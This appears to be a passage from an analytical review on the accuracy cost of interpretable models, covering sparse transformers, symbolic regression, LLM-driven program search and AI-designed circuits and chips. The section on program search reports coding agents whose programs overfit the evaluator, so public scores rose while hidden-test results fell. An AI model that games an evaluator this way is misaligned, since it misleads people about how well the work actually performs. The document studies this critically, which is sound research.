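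In its developer's own comparison, Steerling comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The models also differ in their training data and design. Training the same network with and without concepts would isolate their effect on the score.

The researchers did this with smaller models and concluded that the performance gap stays small and fixed as models grow. The evidence that it stays fixed is weak. Taken literally, their fitted curves imply that with unlimited computing power, a transformer with concepts would reach a loss of 1.19, far better than the 1.86 of an ordinary transformer. A more likely explanation for this apparent advantage is that the concept list takes up most of the parameters in the smallest models, which makes them unusually poor and the later improvement look steep. Madsen and colleagues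 acknowledge this bias.

### Transformers with most weights at zero

Backpacks and Steerling leave the transformer unreadable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a study from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the transformer readable. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

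They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with the same loss. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. When the string ends, the network uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

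Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. In ten tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. In 40 tokens, two open brackets give 0.05, so the circuit would treat a nested list as a flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the complete model, a kind of direct test that few explanations of neural networks have passed. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake.

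Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers doubt they will ever match the best models. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller and easier to read but the predictions less accurate. Larger models improved both readability and accuracy, but the researchers struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

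Each circuit also took about a day of a researcher's time and covers only one small task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines weights individually and finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones, far more than in ordinary transformers. But reading ten million weights at one per second would take 116 days, and understanding each weight would still leave much to learn about what they do together.

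### Next-word prediction and the noise argument

Rudin classifies language as a non-noisy problem. This is reasonable for questions with one right answer, but it does not fit next-token prediction, the task language models train on. Many different words could follow "The CEO believes that", so the earlier text does not determine the next token.

Researchers estimate this uncertainty by fitting a curve to the losses of many models and extending it to unlimited model size and data. Madsen and colleagues estimated a loss of 1.86 for ordinary transformers, and the 2022 Chinchilla study estimated 1.69. Those losses correspond to a choice among five or six equally likely tokens. The estimates are rough, and they include the loss from any patterns that transformers cannot learn, but the true uncertainty is very unlikely to be close to zero.

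Large models nevertheless predict text clearly better than small ones. In experiments by Hewitt and colleagues, increasing a transformer's size from 30 million to 124 million parameters reduced its perplexity from 34.4 to 20.2. So noise in the outcome is not enough to make simple models competitive.

The argument from noise fails for language in two ways. First, it assumes that noise causes overfitting, which pushes the analyst towards a simpler class of models. This pressure is weak with more than a trillion training tokens, because even a very large network then overfits much less. Second, Rudin's theory requires that the simpler class can represent the complex one well enough, and no known class of small models can do this for language. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ different ten-word contexts, and nobody has found a short list of features that summarises them. Next-token prediction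 is therefore consistent with her full theory but contradicts the shorter claim that noisy problems have accurate simple models.

The noise is also uneven across tokens, as it was across borrowers in the earlier example. Suppose that for half of all tokens the context leaves many options open, and every model has a loss of 4 on these. The context determines the other half, such as closing quotation marks, and on these a simple model has a loss of 2 and a large network 0.2. The average losses are 3.0 and 2.1, or perplexities of about 20 and 8. The large network is far ahead because it does better on the predictable tokens, even though the task is very noisy.

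Unlike raw text, tables such as FICO's have a small number of columns that each mean something alone. The four text data sets in Singh and colleagues' study offer a rough check on whether this difference matters more than noise. Fine-tuned BERT made the most errors on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews (12.5%), so these may be the noisiest data, but phrase counts trailed it by 12.5 points. On the tweets, BERT made half as many errors and phrase counts trailed by only 4.6 points. Singh and colleagues suggest that the tweets depend less on combinations of words. These results fit the view that a simple model does well when single features carry most of the information, though four data sets can't settle the question.

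### Explanations that improve predictions

Language models can also write explanations of patterns in a table. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, argues that good explanations make predictions more accurate, so the trade-off between accuracy and explainability is not fundamental. In his method, RashomonLLM, a language model writes rules that describe the training data, uses them to predict new cases, and revises them based on its mistakes. Li repeats this from about 50 different starting instructions, hiding a random fifth of the columns each time, and keeps the claims that appear in most of the resulting explanations. A typical claim is that a high balance makes recent customers more likely to leave the bank.

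On data about bank customers, the method had an AUC of 0.912, compared with 0.906 for the winner of a public competition and 0.892 for a sparse decision tree. On clicks in a live-streaming app, its AUC was 0.842, compared with 0.833 for the best specialised network. The explanations seem to help. Without them, the language model's accuracy on the clicks fell from 77.1% to 65.0%. On the bank data it fell less, from 92.1% to 90.3%, which is about the same as the competition winner's 90.2%.

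But an explanation that helps a black box is not a readable model, because the language model still turns the rules into predictions and may not use only the rules, even when instructed to. In Li's test on artificial credit scores, a formula computed the scores exactly from four features, yet GPT-4o's predictions had a typical error of 0.81 points even when it received what Li calls the ground-truth explanation. Either the model applied the explanation imperfectly or the explanation left something out, so someone who read the explanation would not know exactly what the model would predict.

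Li also uses "faithful" unusually, to mean that an explanation is close to the true pattern in the data. Critics of post-hoc explanations ask instead whether an explanation matches what the model computes. An explanation could describe bank customers correctly and still misdescribe the model. Li's proof that faithful explanations exist assumes that a badly wrong explanation cannot lead to accurate predictions. The earlier example of two credit bureaus with identical records contradicts this assumption, because a model can give late payments at one bureau the wrong sign and still predict perfectly.

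A direct test would be to have people or a short program apply the final rules without the language model. If they still reached an AUC of 0.912, the rules would be a readable model that beats the black boxes. Until someone tries this, the sparse tree is the only fully readable model in Li's comparison on the bank data, and it trails his method by two AUC points.

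## Formulas and programs found by search

Li's method still needs a language model to turn its rules into predictions. A formula or program doesn't, and anyone who runs it on the same data gets the same answer. Computers can now search for both, and on some scientific problems they find very short ones that fit the data almost perfectly. But an accurate short formula can still be the wrong law, and a program can solve a problem without anyone knowing why it works.

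### How a computer searches for a formula

Ordinary regression fits the constants in an equation whose form is fixed in advance, while symbolic regression searches for the form as well. Its algorithms store each formula as a tree of operations. In the tree for 365 × a^1.5, the multiplication is at the top, with 365 on one branch and a power on the other, and the power has a and 1.5 below it. Researchers usually measure a formula's length by its number of nodes, which is five in this example.

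Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes PySR, an open-source program that searches by imitating evolution:

1. It creates 40 populations of 1,000 random formulas, each with three nodes.
2. It draws 12 formulas from a population and usually picks the most accurate, after a penalty for lengths that are already common there.
3. It makes a random change to a copy of the winner, such as replacing a plus with a times or deleting a branch. About one time in 100, it swaps branches between two winners instead. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population.
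4. After many such changes, it simplifies the formulas and adjusts their constants with BFGS, a standard method that uses the slope of the error to reduce it.
5. It records the most accurate formula found so far at each length, moves some formulas between populations and repeats the process.

PySR simplifies formulas only occasionally because a pointless formula can be a step towards a useful one. For example, x × x − x × x equals zero, but changing one x to y gives x × x − x × y.

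The search ends with a list of the best formula at each length, called a Pareto front. The user then decides how much more accurate a formula must be to justify an extra node.

### Six planets

Johannes Kepler knew of six planets when he discovered the relation between a planet's distance from the Sun and the time it takes to complete an orbit. Here are modern values, with distances as multiples of the Earth's:

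| | Mercury | Venus | Earth | Mars | Jupiter | Saturn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (a) | 0.387 | 0.723 | 1.000 | 1.524 | 5.203 | 9.537 |
| Period (days) | 88 | 225 | 365 | 687 | 4,333 | 10,759 |

If the search may use only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers, every formula has an odd number of nodes. The next table gives a good candidate at each length. The error is the root mean squared error. The score is PySR's measure for choosing a formula, and *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes it as the fall in the logarithm of the loss for each added node. The loss here is the mean squared error.

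| Nodes | Formula for the period | Error (days) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,743 | 3,874 | – |
| 3 | 1,039a | 765 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 364.7a^1.5007 | 0.51 | 7.3 |
| 7 | 364.4a^1.5010 + 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.7 |

Going from three nodes to five cuts the error from about two years to half a day. Adding two more nodes halves the error again, but only by fitting the rounding in the data, and moves the exponent further from Kepler's 3/2. The score therefore peaks at five nodes, after which the gain in accuracy no longer justifies the added length. A person still has to guess that the exponent 1.5007 stands for 3/2.

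The front also leaves out less accurate formulas of the same length. The straight line 1,161a − 814 has five nodes and an error of 477 days, and it gives Mercury a period of −364 days. Its predictions get worse farther from the Sun. Neptune, 30.07 times as far from the Sun as the Earth, takes about 60,190 days to orbit. The power law predicts 60,280 days and the straight line 34,100.

### Accurate formulas that are not the law

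Cranmer tested PySR and five other programs on nine laws that scientists originally found from data, with five attempts at each. PySR found seven of the laws, including Kepler's, on every attempt, so it succeeded in 35 of 45 attempts. DSR succeeded in 22, Operon in nine and QLattice in five. Two neural-network methods, EQL and SR-Transformer, had no successes. All six programs failed every time on Planck's law of radiation and on Rydberg's formula for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen. Cranmer wrote PySR and judged by eye whether each formula was right, and he acknowledges that he was more likely to run his own program without technical problems.

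A larger test had worse results. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, updated SRBench, the main benchmark for symbolic regression, and ran 25 methods on 24 data sets. Twelve of these were on physical laws and empirical relationships. The methods recovered only one law from first principles, Leavitt's, which relates a star's brightness to the period of its pulsation. For each data set, Aldeia and colleagues report the formula that came closest to the accepted one in length and accuracy. On Kepler's data, it was

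1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78

The formula's R², the share of variation it explains, rounds to 1.00. But tanh never rises above 1, so the formula's output never exceeds 2.76. The researchers had standardised the data, so the output is in standard deviations above the average period. If they used all six planets to standardise it, the formula implies that no planet can take more than about 37 years to orbit the Sun, but Neptune takes 165.

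The standardisation may also explain why none of the methods, including PySR, recovered Kepler's law. On standardised data, the law becomes c₁(a + c₂)^1.5 − c₃, which has nine nodes instead of five.

With a moderate tolerance, the tanh formula and Kepler's law belong to the same Rashomon set on these six planets, but data from outside the planets' range easily separate them. In *ERBench*, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that researchers who want to discover laws should test whether an algorithm recovers known formulas, because accuracy within the range of the training data can mislead.

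Noise makes it harder to recover the true formula. Kahlmeyer and colleagues compare x² with x² + log x. At x = 100, the logarithm adds less than 5 to 10,000, so a small amount of noise hides it. Leaving it out barely affects predictions in that range, but gives the wrong law. Noise can also make a wrong formula fit better than the right one. On Edwin Hubble's 1929 measurements of galaxies, a three-node formula almost identical to his law has an R² of 0.86. Aldeia and colleagues think that longer formulas with a higher R² are often fitting the noise.

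Kahlmeyer and colleagues also report that the longer the true formula is, the harder it is to recover with any known method. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no accurate formula exists.

### Formulas against boosted trees

*SRBench++*, a benchmark in which experts also judge the formulas, states that symbolic regression can be about as accurate as deep networks and tree ensembles. The main evidence comes from the original SRBench, introduced in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021), which compared 14 symbolic methods with seven other machine-learning methods on 252 problems. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (2023) reports that evolutionary symbolic methods tended to do best on real-world tables in that comparison.

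Aldeia and colleagues point out that half of the "real-world" problems, those without a known formula, were variations on a single family of artificial data sets. These data were generated by mathematical functions, which probably favours methods that search for such functions. Aldeia and colleagues limited this family to a quarter of their general data sets, but they did not include boosted trees, so their update cannot correct the comparison.

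Other benchmarks suggest an accuracy gap remains. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, symbolic regression and explainable boosting machines did best when the outcome was a number, but on TabArena, tuned boosted trees usually beat explainable boosting machines when also predicting numbers. A lender therefore has little reason to expect a formula to match a well-tuned ensemble on an ordinary table, since the data may not follow any short law.

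### Whether language models discover laws or recall them

A language model can also propose formulas, and the science in its training data may help it choose sensible ones. But if that data included a physics textbook, the model may reproduce a memorized formula. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) finds signs of this on a standard set of physics formulas, where the error fell suddenly rather than gradually.

The benchmark has 239 less familiar problems from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, which are meant to prevent systems from recalling known formulas. One group consists of known laws solved for a different variable. For instance, Kepler's law could become a formula for distance given the period, a = (P/365.25)^(2/3). The other group combines known scientific terms with invented but plausible ones. The best system tested in 2025 found the correct formula for 31.5% of the problems. GPT-4o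 graded the formulas. It agreed with human judges on 94.6% of a sample of 130 problems, according to *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026).

The invented terms are the better test of discovery, because a model could solve a rewritten law by recalling the original and rearranging it. Much stronger language models have appeared since, so the 31.5% figure is probably out of date, but separating recall from discovery is still a problem.

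### Searching for programs

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for programs instead of formulas. AlphaEvolve, its successor, works on larger pieces of code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure:

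1. A person writes instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that gives any candidate program a score.
2. Language models read some of the earlier programs and propose changes.
3. The system runs each new program and scores it.
4. It keeps the best correct programs, along with some variety in length and complexity, and returns to the second step.

The best-known result from FunSearch concerns cap sets. In a grid with three positions along each dimension, a cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points. The largest cap set previously known had 496 of them, and FunSearch found one with 512. The language model wrote only a function that gives each point a priority, and fixed code added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. Any two points determine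 the third point on their line, so a computer can verify the cap set by checking 130,816 pairs, even if nobody understands the function.

The researchers also used FunSearch to find building blocks for cap sets in many more dimensions, and reading the code helped them improve the result. One successful function was about two dozen lines long. It contained decimal constants with no obvious meaning, but it also treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three. The researchers recognised this as a symmetry, limited the next search to solutions that had it, and found a better construction. The size of the largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like Cⁿ, and the new construction raised the proven lower limit on C from 2.2180 to 2.2202. In 1,000 dimensions, that makes the cap set guaranteed to exist about 2.7 times as large.

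Open-source systems now do similar work. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. EvoX (March 2026) also changes its own search strategy during a run.

People still do much of the thinking in these searches. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out how to express what they wanted it to optimise.

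### What changes during a program search

A higher score may come from a new idea or just from better constants. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems on mathematical constructions and programming contests. On the mathematical tasks, the best program was typically a third longer than the starting program and had 70% more numerical constants. Changes to constants were the most common kind of edit. About 30% of the lines added in a typical run were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier.

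The researchers then used a standard method to tune the constants in programs from partway through the mathematical runs, with 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final result. On one problem about placing points in a triangle, a tuned earlier program scored 0.886, compared with 0.521 for the full search. A mathematician reading the final program could therefore waste time looking for an idea in code that later edits added for little benefit.

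Many details of a program are also accidental. When Pelleriti and colleagues gave a language model the prompt that had produced a breakthrough, it almost never wrote the same program again. The new programs typically reached 76% of the original program's score.

Some programs had merely overfit the evaluator. On the programming contests, two of the four systems did worse on hidden tests for at least 30% of the problems, even though their public scores had improved. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points in the hidden tests and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. Without the hidden tests, a reader who understood every line of ShinkaEvolve's program might still have missed the loss.

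### Readable symbols, a readable model and a reason

Advocates of these methods often call their results interpretable because they are formulas or code. That could mean that the result uses readable symbols, that a person can follow it from input to output, or that someone can say why it works. The table shows how a result can be interpretable in one of these senses but not another.

| Output | Readable symbols | A person can follow it | Someone can say why it works |
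|---|---|---|---|
| A large neural network printed as code | Yes | No | No |
| Bode's law | Yes | Yes | No |
| FunSearch's two-dozen-line function | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Kepler's law in 1619 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kepler's law after Newton | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any neural network is a formula. One with millions of weights could be printed as a Python file, but nobody could follow the calculation, even though every symbol would be readable. A short program can have the same problem if it calls a large software library. In the study by Pelleriti and colleagues, edits that added an outside library were the most likely to raise the score. Such edits can make a program look simpler while moving most of the computation into code the reader never sees.

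Bode's law gives the planets' distances from the Sun, in astronomical units, as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ. The formula is easy to follow, and PySR found it on all five attempts. It gives 19.6 for Uranus, close to the actual 19.2, but 38.8 for Neptune, which is at 30.1. Scientists have no accepted explanation of why the formula should hold, so they had no good way to know in advance where it would fail.

Kepler could calculate with his own law but could not derive it. Isaac Newton derived it in 1687 from his theory of gravity. The derivation did not make the formula shorter or more accurate on the six known planets, but it gave people a reason to expect the law to hold for planets that nobody had yet seen, and to apply it to moons, with a different constant.

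The claim that interpretable models lose little accuracy requires only that a person can follow the model. A lender's scorecard meets that standard even if nobody knows why borrowers with older accounts default less often. Knowing why a relationship holds matters more when someone wants to use a formula outside the range of its data.

### What a limit on length costs

For Kepler's data, limiting formulas to five nodes adds a quarter of a day of error, all of it from rounding, while limiting them to three nodes adds about two years. The accuracy lost therefore depends mainly on whether the law can be written within the limit.

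Aldeia and colleagues found the same pattern on most of their scientific data sets. Almost no method found a formula that was both shorter and more accurate than the accepted one. The methods' longer formulas fitted better, and their shorter ones fitted worse. In the original SRBench, according to quotations in Langdon's bibliography, Operon's formulas were significantly more accurate and those from another method, FEAT, were significantly smaller. So even among formulas, people who want the shortest ones may have to accept some loss of accuracy.

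The results on tuned constants suggest that some of the programs' added length was unnecessary, at least on mathematical tasks, but Pelleriti and colleagues did not limit program length. A direct test would run the same search with and without a limit of, say, 50 lines, tune the constants of both final programs and compare them on hidden tests. Library code would need to count towards the limit, because otherwise the search could meet the limit by importing the complicated parts.

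## Whether the argument carries over to engineering designs made by AI

AI systems also design radio circuits, chip layouts and controllers, and engineers often can't tell why these designs work. Engineers who insist on a readable design may have to accept worse performance, just as lenders who insist on a scorecard may have to accept worse predictions. The reasons for expecting only a small loss in performance carry over only partly. Many specifications allow a slightly worse design, but a simulator's scores contain almost none of the noise that helps simple models compete with complex ones on tabular data.

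### A filter with a loss limit

*Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026) studies radio-circuit components that an algorithm draws on an 18 × 18 grid. Each tile either holds metal or is empty, so there are about 3 × 10⁹⁷ possible layouts, and the results look like QR codes. In the Rashomon argument, these layouts take the place of the model class. A layout's loss is its shortfall in measured performance, and the tolerance is the margin the specification allows. A layout is readable if an engineer can divide it into familiar parts, such as inductors, capacitors and transmission lines, and predict its behaviour from them.

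Suppose a filter may lose at most 1 decibel (dB) of signal, which is about 21% of the power. The best layout of any kind loses 0.60 dB on average, and the best readable one loses 0.75 dB. Fabrication makes the loss vary from chip to chip, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10 dB.

| | Best layout | Best readable layout |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.60 dB | 0.75 dB |
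| Power that gets through | 87% | 84% |
| Chips that pass with a limit of 1.0 dB | 99.997% | 99.4% |
| Chips that pass with a limit of 0.8 dB | 97.7% | 69.1% |

If the factory wants the average to be two standard deviations inside the limit, the cut-off is 0.80 dB and the tolerance is 0.20 dB, which puts the readable layout in the Rashomon set. This tolerance has a firmer basis than most choices of θ in prediction, but it depends on the customer's limit. If the customer tightens the limit to 0.8 dB, the tolerance falls to zero and the readable layout is no longer in the set.

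### Whether good layouts have readable neighbours

The theorem about distances requires a readable design near every good one, and performance that changes smoothly between them. A simple measure of distance is the number of tiles on which two layouts differ, but performance can change abruptly between layouts that are close by this measure. In one of Zhou and Sengupta's examples, changing two tiles cut the loss from 0.799 to 0.456 dB, because the change disconnected a metal plate from the ground and joined it to the signal path.

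The steepest rate of change, K, is therefore at least 0.17 dB per tile. With a tolerance of 0.20 dB, the theorem applies only to readable layouts that differ from a good one by a single tile. A layout that looks like a QR code is unlikely to be one tile away from a readable one.

Performance often changes more smoothly when an engineer adjusts the dimensions of a standard part. *Globalized parametric optimization of microwave components* uses features of a circuit's response that depend almost linearly on the circuit's geometry. Even so, in tests on three components, local searches from several starting points often ended in inferior designs.

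Two layouts can also behave alike without sharing many tiles. Zhou and Sengupta gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, eight optimised layouts as text and asked it to convert each one into a circuit of familiar components and predict its electrical response from 20 to 100 GHz, without a calculator or simulator. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the largest possible error, its average error was 0.30, compared with 0.76 for a constant guess. The predicted curves mostly had the right shape but were too low in frequency. Correcting all of them by one factor reduced the error between 20 and 80 GHz from 0.28 to 0.08, although the researchers chose that factor using the same eight layouts.

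These results suggest that fairly ordinary circuits can behave much like the optimised layouts, which gives some support to the closeness premise. But someone would still have to turn a circuit diagram into a readable layout, fit it into the same space and simulate it, which Zhou and Sengupta did not do.

Limited space could be the main obstacle to applying the argument to engineering designs. Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* describes three free-form components, up to 500 times smaller than earlier ones, for chips that process light. A readable component might perform just as well if it were larger, but a specification that limits area would rule it out.

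### Many good designs, few of them readable

Engineers often find several designs that meet the same target. *Efficient Automatic Design of a 2D TMD FET*, a study of a type of transistor, notes that several sets of dimensions can give the same performance. For grid layouts, however, counting good designs can be misleading. If 20 isolated tiles can each be present or absent without affecting the signal, one good layout has 2²⁰, or about a million, equivalent versions. Removing them makes the layout tidier but doesn't make it easier to understand how the remaining tiles work.

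Claude also repaired five of seven layouts that had failed their specifications, changing at most 12 tiles in each. Acceptable layouts can therefore be close to unacceptable ones. But there are more than 10²¹ ways to change up to 12 tiles, so the repairs are weak evidence of how common acceptable layouts are, and no evidence of how many are readable.

### What replaces noise in the outcomes

The argument that noise leads to simple models fails at its first step here, because a simulator normally gives the same layout the same score every time. A design therefore can't score best through a lucky sample of outcomes, and the engineer has no gap between training and test scores to reduce by choosing a simpler class of designs.

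Variation in fabrication is the most obvious substitute for flipped labels, but unlike them, it doesn't necessarily shrink the differences between designs. If fabrication adds the same spread to both filters, the average difference between them is still 0.15 dB. The readable filter benefits only if it is less sensitive to variation. Suppose the free-form layout depends on very narrow gaps, so its standard deviation is 0.20 dB, while the readable layout's is 0.10 dB. With a limit of 1.0 dB, 97.7% of the free-form chips pass, compared with 99.4% of the readable ones.

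A free search can also account for variation. *Fully Automatically Synthesized mm-Wave Low-Noise Amplifiers for 5G/6G Applications* (2025) describes a method that considers changes in manufacturing, voltage and temperature. But *End-to-End AI and Transfer Learning-Based Power Amplifier Synthesis* (2026) reports that most AI methods for high-frequency circuits either target a single set of conditions or need computationally intensive simulations of many, so many methods may still produce fragile designs.

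Errors in the score are another possible substitute. Full simulations are slow, so designers often train a neural network to predict their results. A search that relies on the network will tend to pick layouts whose performance the network overestimates, much as a learning algorithm tends to pick models whose training error is low by luck. Running the full simulation on the top candidates reveals many of these mistakes.

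A design can also overfit the tasks that engineers use to score it, as some discovered programs do. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports results for Frostbite, a processor designed by AI agents at Architect Labs. In the company's simulations, Frostbite's performance per watt was 6.02 times that of a conventional core on the ten workloads that guided the design, but 3.83 times on 15 others. The two groups of workloads may differ in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show whether a simpler processor's advantage would have shrunk less.

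### Radio circuits in two styles

Zhou and Sengupta's layouts come from a design framework developed by Emir Ali Karahan, first author of a 2024 *Nature Communications* article on designing radio circuits with deep learning. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* explains the Princeton group's approach. Engineers choose the type of circuit and the performance they want. A network trained on many simulations then estimates how new layouts will behave, so a search can try thousands of them. The circuits the group built performed as well as those of experienced engineers, and sometimes better.

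This comparison mixes the effect of readability with the effect of trying more layouts. An engineer who adjusts a standard layout by hand tries far fewer layouts than a computer does. If the computer searched only readable layouts, it might keep much of the improvement.

Electronics For You also describes a setting for layout style. One mode is for the highest performance, while another produces more traditional layouts that are easier to analyse and repair. ISSCC-KB's *Princeton University*, an index of conference papers, lists a 2026 paper by Jonathan Zhou, Karahan and colleagues on amplifiers with a style that ranges from "classical" to "non-intuitive". Running both modes on the same specification would come close to measuring how much performance the more readable layouts lose. Electronics For You presents the choice as a trade-off but gives no figures.

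*End to End RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design* states that free-form designs can break many of the trade-offs of known circuits. Karahan, Shao and Sengupta make a more cautious claim in *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, that such designs can "potentially" outperform those based on templates.

Templates also don't represent readable designs in general, just as CART trees don't represent readable models in general. The University of Waterloo's *Automated design framework delivers a GaN power amplifier* (2026) describes a search without a fixed template that still represents parts of the amplifier as graphs of connected elements. An engineer can probably follow such a graph more easily than a grid of tiles. The Waterloo team built a working 10-watt amplifier this way, so readable designs need not be textbook designs.

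### Chip floorplans and the AlphaChip dispute

Designing a chip includes deciding where its large blocks, such as memories, will go. Google DeepMind's AlphaChip learns to place them by trial and error. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, Google has used AlphaChip for three generations of its AI chips, and DeepMind calls the layouts "superhuman".

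Whether AlphaChip fits that description depends on the baselines, which other researchers have disputed. The original study compared AlphaChip with human experts and with simulated annealing, a standard method that makes random changes and accepts fewer harmful ones over time. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) tests three versions of AlphaChip against both baselines and a commercial program from Cadence. One version starts from the pretrained network that Google released in 2024.

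Even a fair comparison of these methods would not measure how much layout quality is lost by requiring readability. Simulated annealing and the commercial program don't have to produce layouts that a person can explain. The experts' layouts are probably more readable, but their quality also depends on how much time and skill the experts had. If those layouts were weak, the comparison would exaggerate the loss.

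An unfamiliar layout can also be easy to understand. Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that two of AlphaChip's developers told a conference that the system once arranged components in a doughnut shape, which surprised engineers before it proved better. The shape is easy to describe, and an engineer who worked out why it helped could add it to the list of readable designs.

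Another placement method, MaskRegulate, rewards layouts that put blocks near the edges of the chip, as experts tend to. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes this reward as a way to improve quality, so following expert habits may sometimes raise performance instead of lowering it. Running MaskRegulate with and without the reward would measure the effect of this habit, although a layout with blocks at the edges isn't necessarily readable.

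### Controllers turned into trees

A controller chooses an action, such as braking or turning, from the current state of a machine. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, which turns a deep network that controls a machine into a decision tree:

1. VIPER runs the current controller, initially the network itself, and records the states it encounters.
2. It labels each state with the action that the network would choose and adds it to the earlier data.
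3. It draws a sample from the data, favouring states where a bad action is costly.
4. CART fits a tree to the sample, and this tree is the controller for the next round. After the last round, VIPER keeps the best tree.

*MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several controllers at once, explains that the weight of a state in the third step is the value of following the network minus the value of the worst action. If these values are 100 and 98 for one state, its weight is 2. If they are 100 and 20 for another, its weight is 80, so VIPER draws the second state 40 times as often as the first.

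The tree and the network do the same task, so an analyst can compare their performance directly. The 2018 paper proves that the tree's total shortfall over T steps is T times its average loss per step. For example, an average loss of 0.01 over 200 steps lowers the total reward by 2 points.

A tree's shortfall against its network means little unless the analyst also reports the tree's size. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's trees have too many nodes for a person to work through, so a VIPER tree that matches its network may not be readable. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that the trees are also not the best possible for their size. The gap between a small VIPER tree and its network may therefore overstate how much performance a controller must lose to be readable.

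Training a tree to copy one network can make the problem harder than necessary. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, and the network picks a side according to tiny differences in position. A tree needs many splits to copy these choices, but a tree that always goes left performs just as well. VIPER may give these states a high weight, because driving into the obstacle would be much worse than passing it. Searching directly for a good small tree avoids this problem, since the tree doesn't have to match the network.

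### Slack in the specification

If the limit is 1.0 dB, a customer may gain nothing from the free-form filter's extra 0.15 dB. An engineer can then give up that 0.15 dB and choose a layout that colleagues can check and repair. This matters because Zhou and Sengupta say there is no established way to find out what went wrong when a free-form layout fails.

However, a competitor may find a use for the same slack. The transmitter needs about 3.5% more power to deliver the same signal through the readable filter, so a rival could use the better filter to extend battery life, and customers might come to expect the improvement. Designers already work hard for gains of this size. According to the Tom's Hardware article on chip engineers, an AI system at Berkeley took 18 days to improve a rule for managing a processor's memory by 0.9% on a heavily studied benchmark. A readable rule that performed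 1% worse would have erased that gain.

Language models may also make readable layouts less valuable. Each of Claude's repair attempts cost about $3.60 and used up to five simulations. Zhou and Sengupta didn't test random edits with the same budget, so part of Claude's success may have come from trial and error. Claude's account of a layout is a post-hoc explanation, but Rudin's objection to such explanations is weaker here. An engineer can simulate an edit and check whether its effect matches the explanation, whereas a rejected borrower usually has no way to test the reason a lender gives.

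### An experiment on the cost of readability

A direct test could start with 50 filter specifications, each with a loose, a medium and a tight loss limit. Researchers would run the same search twice at each limit, with the same number of simulations and the same allowance for fabrication errors. One run could use any layout, and the other only layouts built from an agreed list of parts. All layouts would have to fit in the same area.

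Engineers who had not seen the layouts would then predict how particular changes would affect each one. If their predictions were no better for the supposedly readable layouts, the agreed list would have failed to make the designs readable. The researchers would also build chips from both sets, because a simulation may miss weaknesses that appear in fabricated chips.

Researchers would report the difference in loss and the share of specifications that each search met at each limit. They would then give teams of engineers failed layouts of both kinds and a fixed number of simulations to repair them. Some teams would have a language model to help, and a program that made random edits would serve as the baseline.
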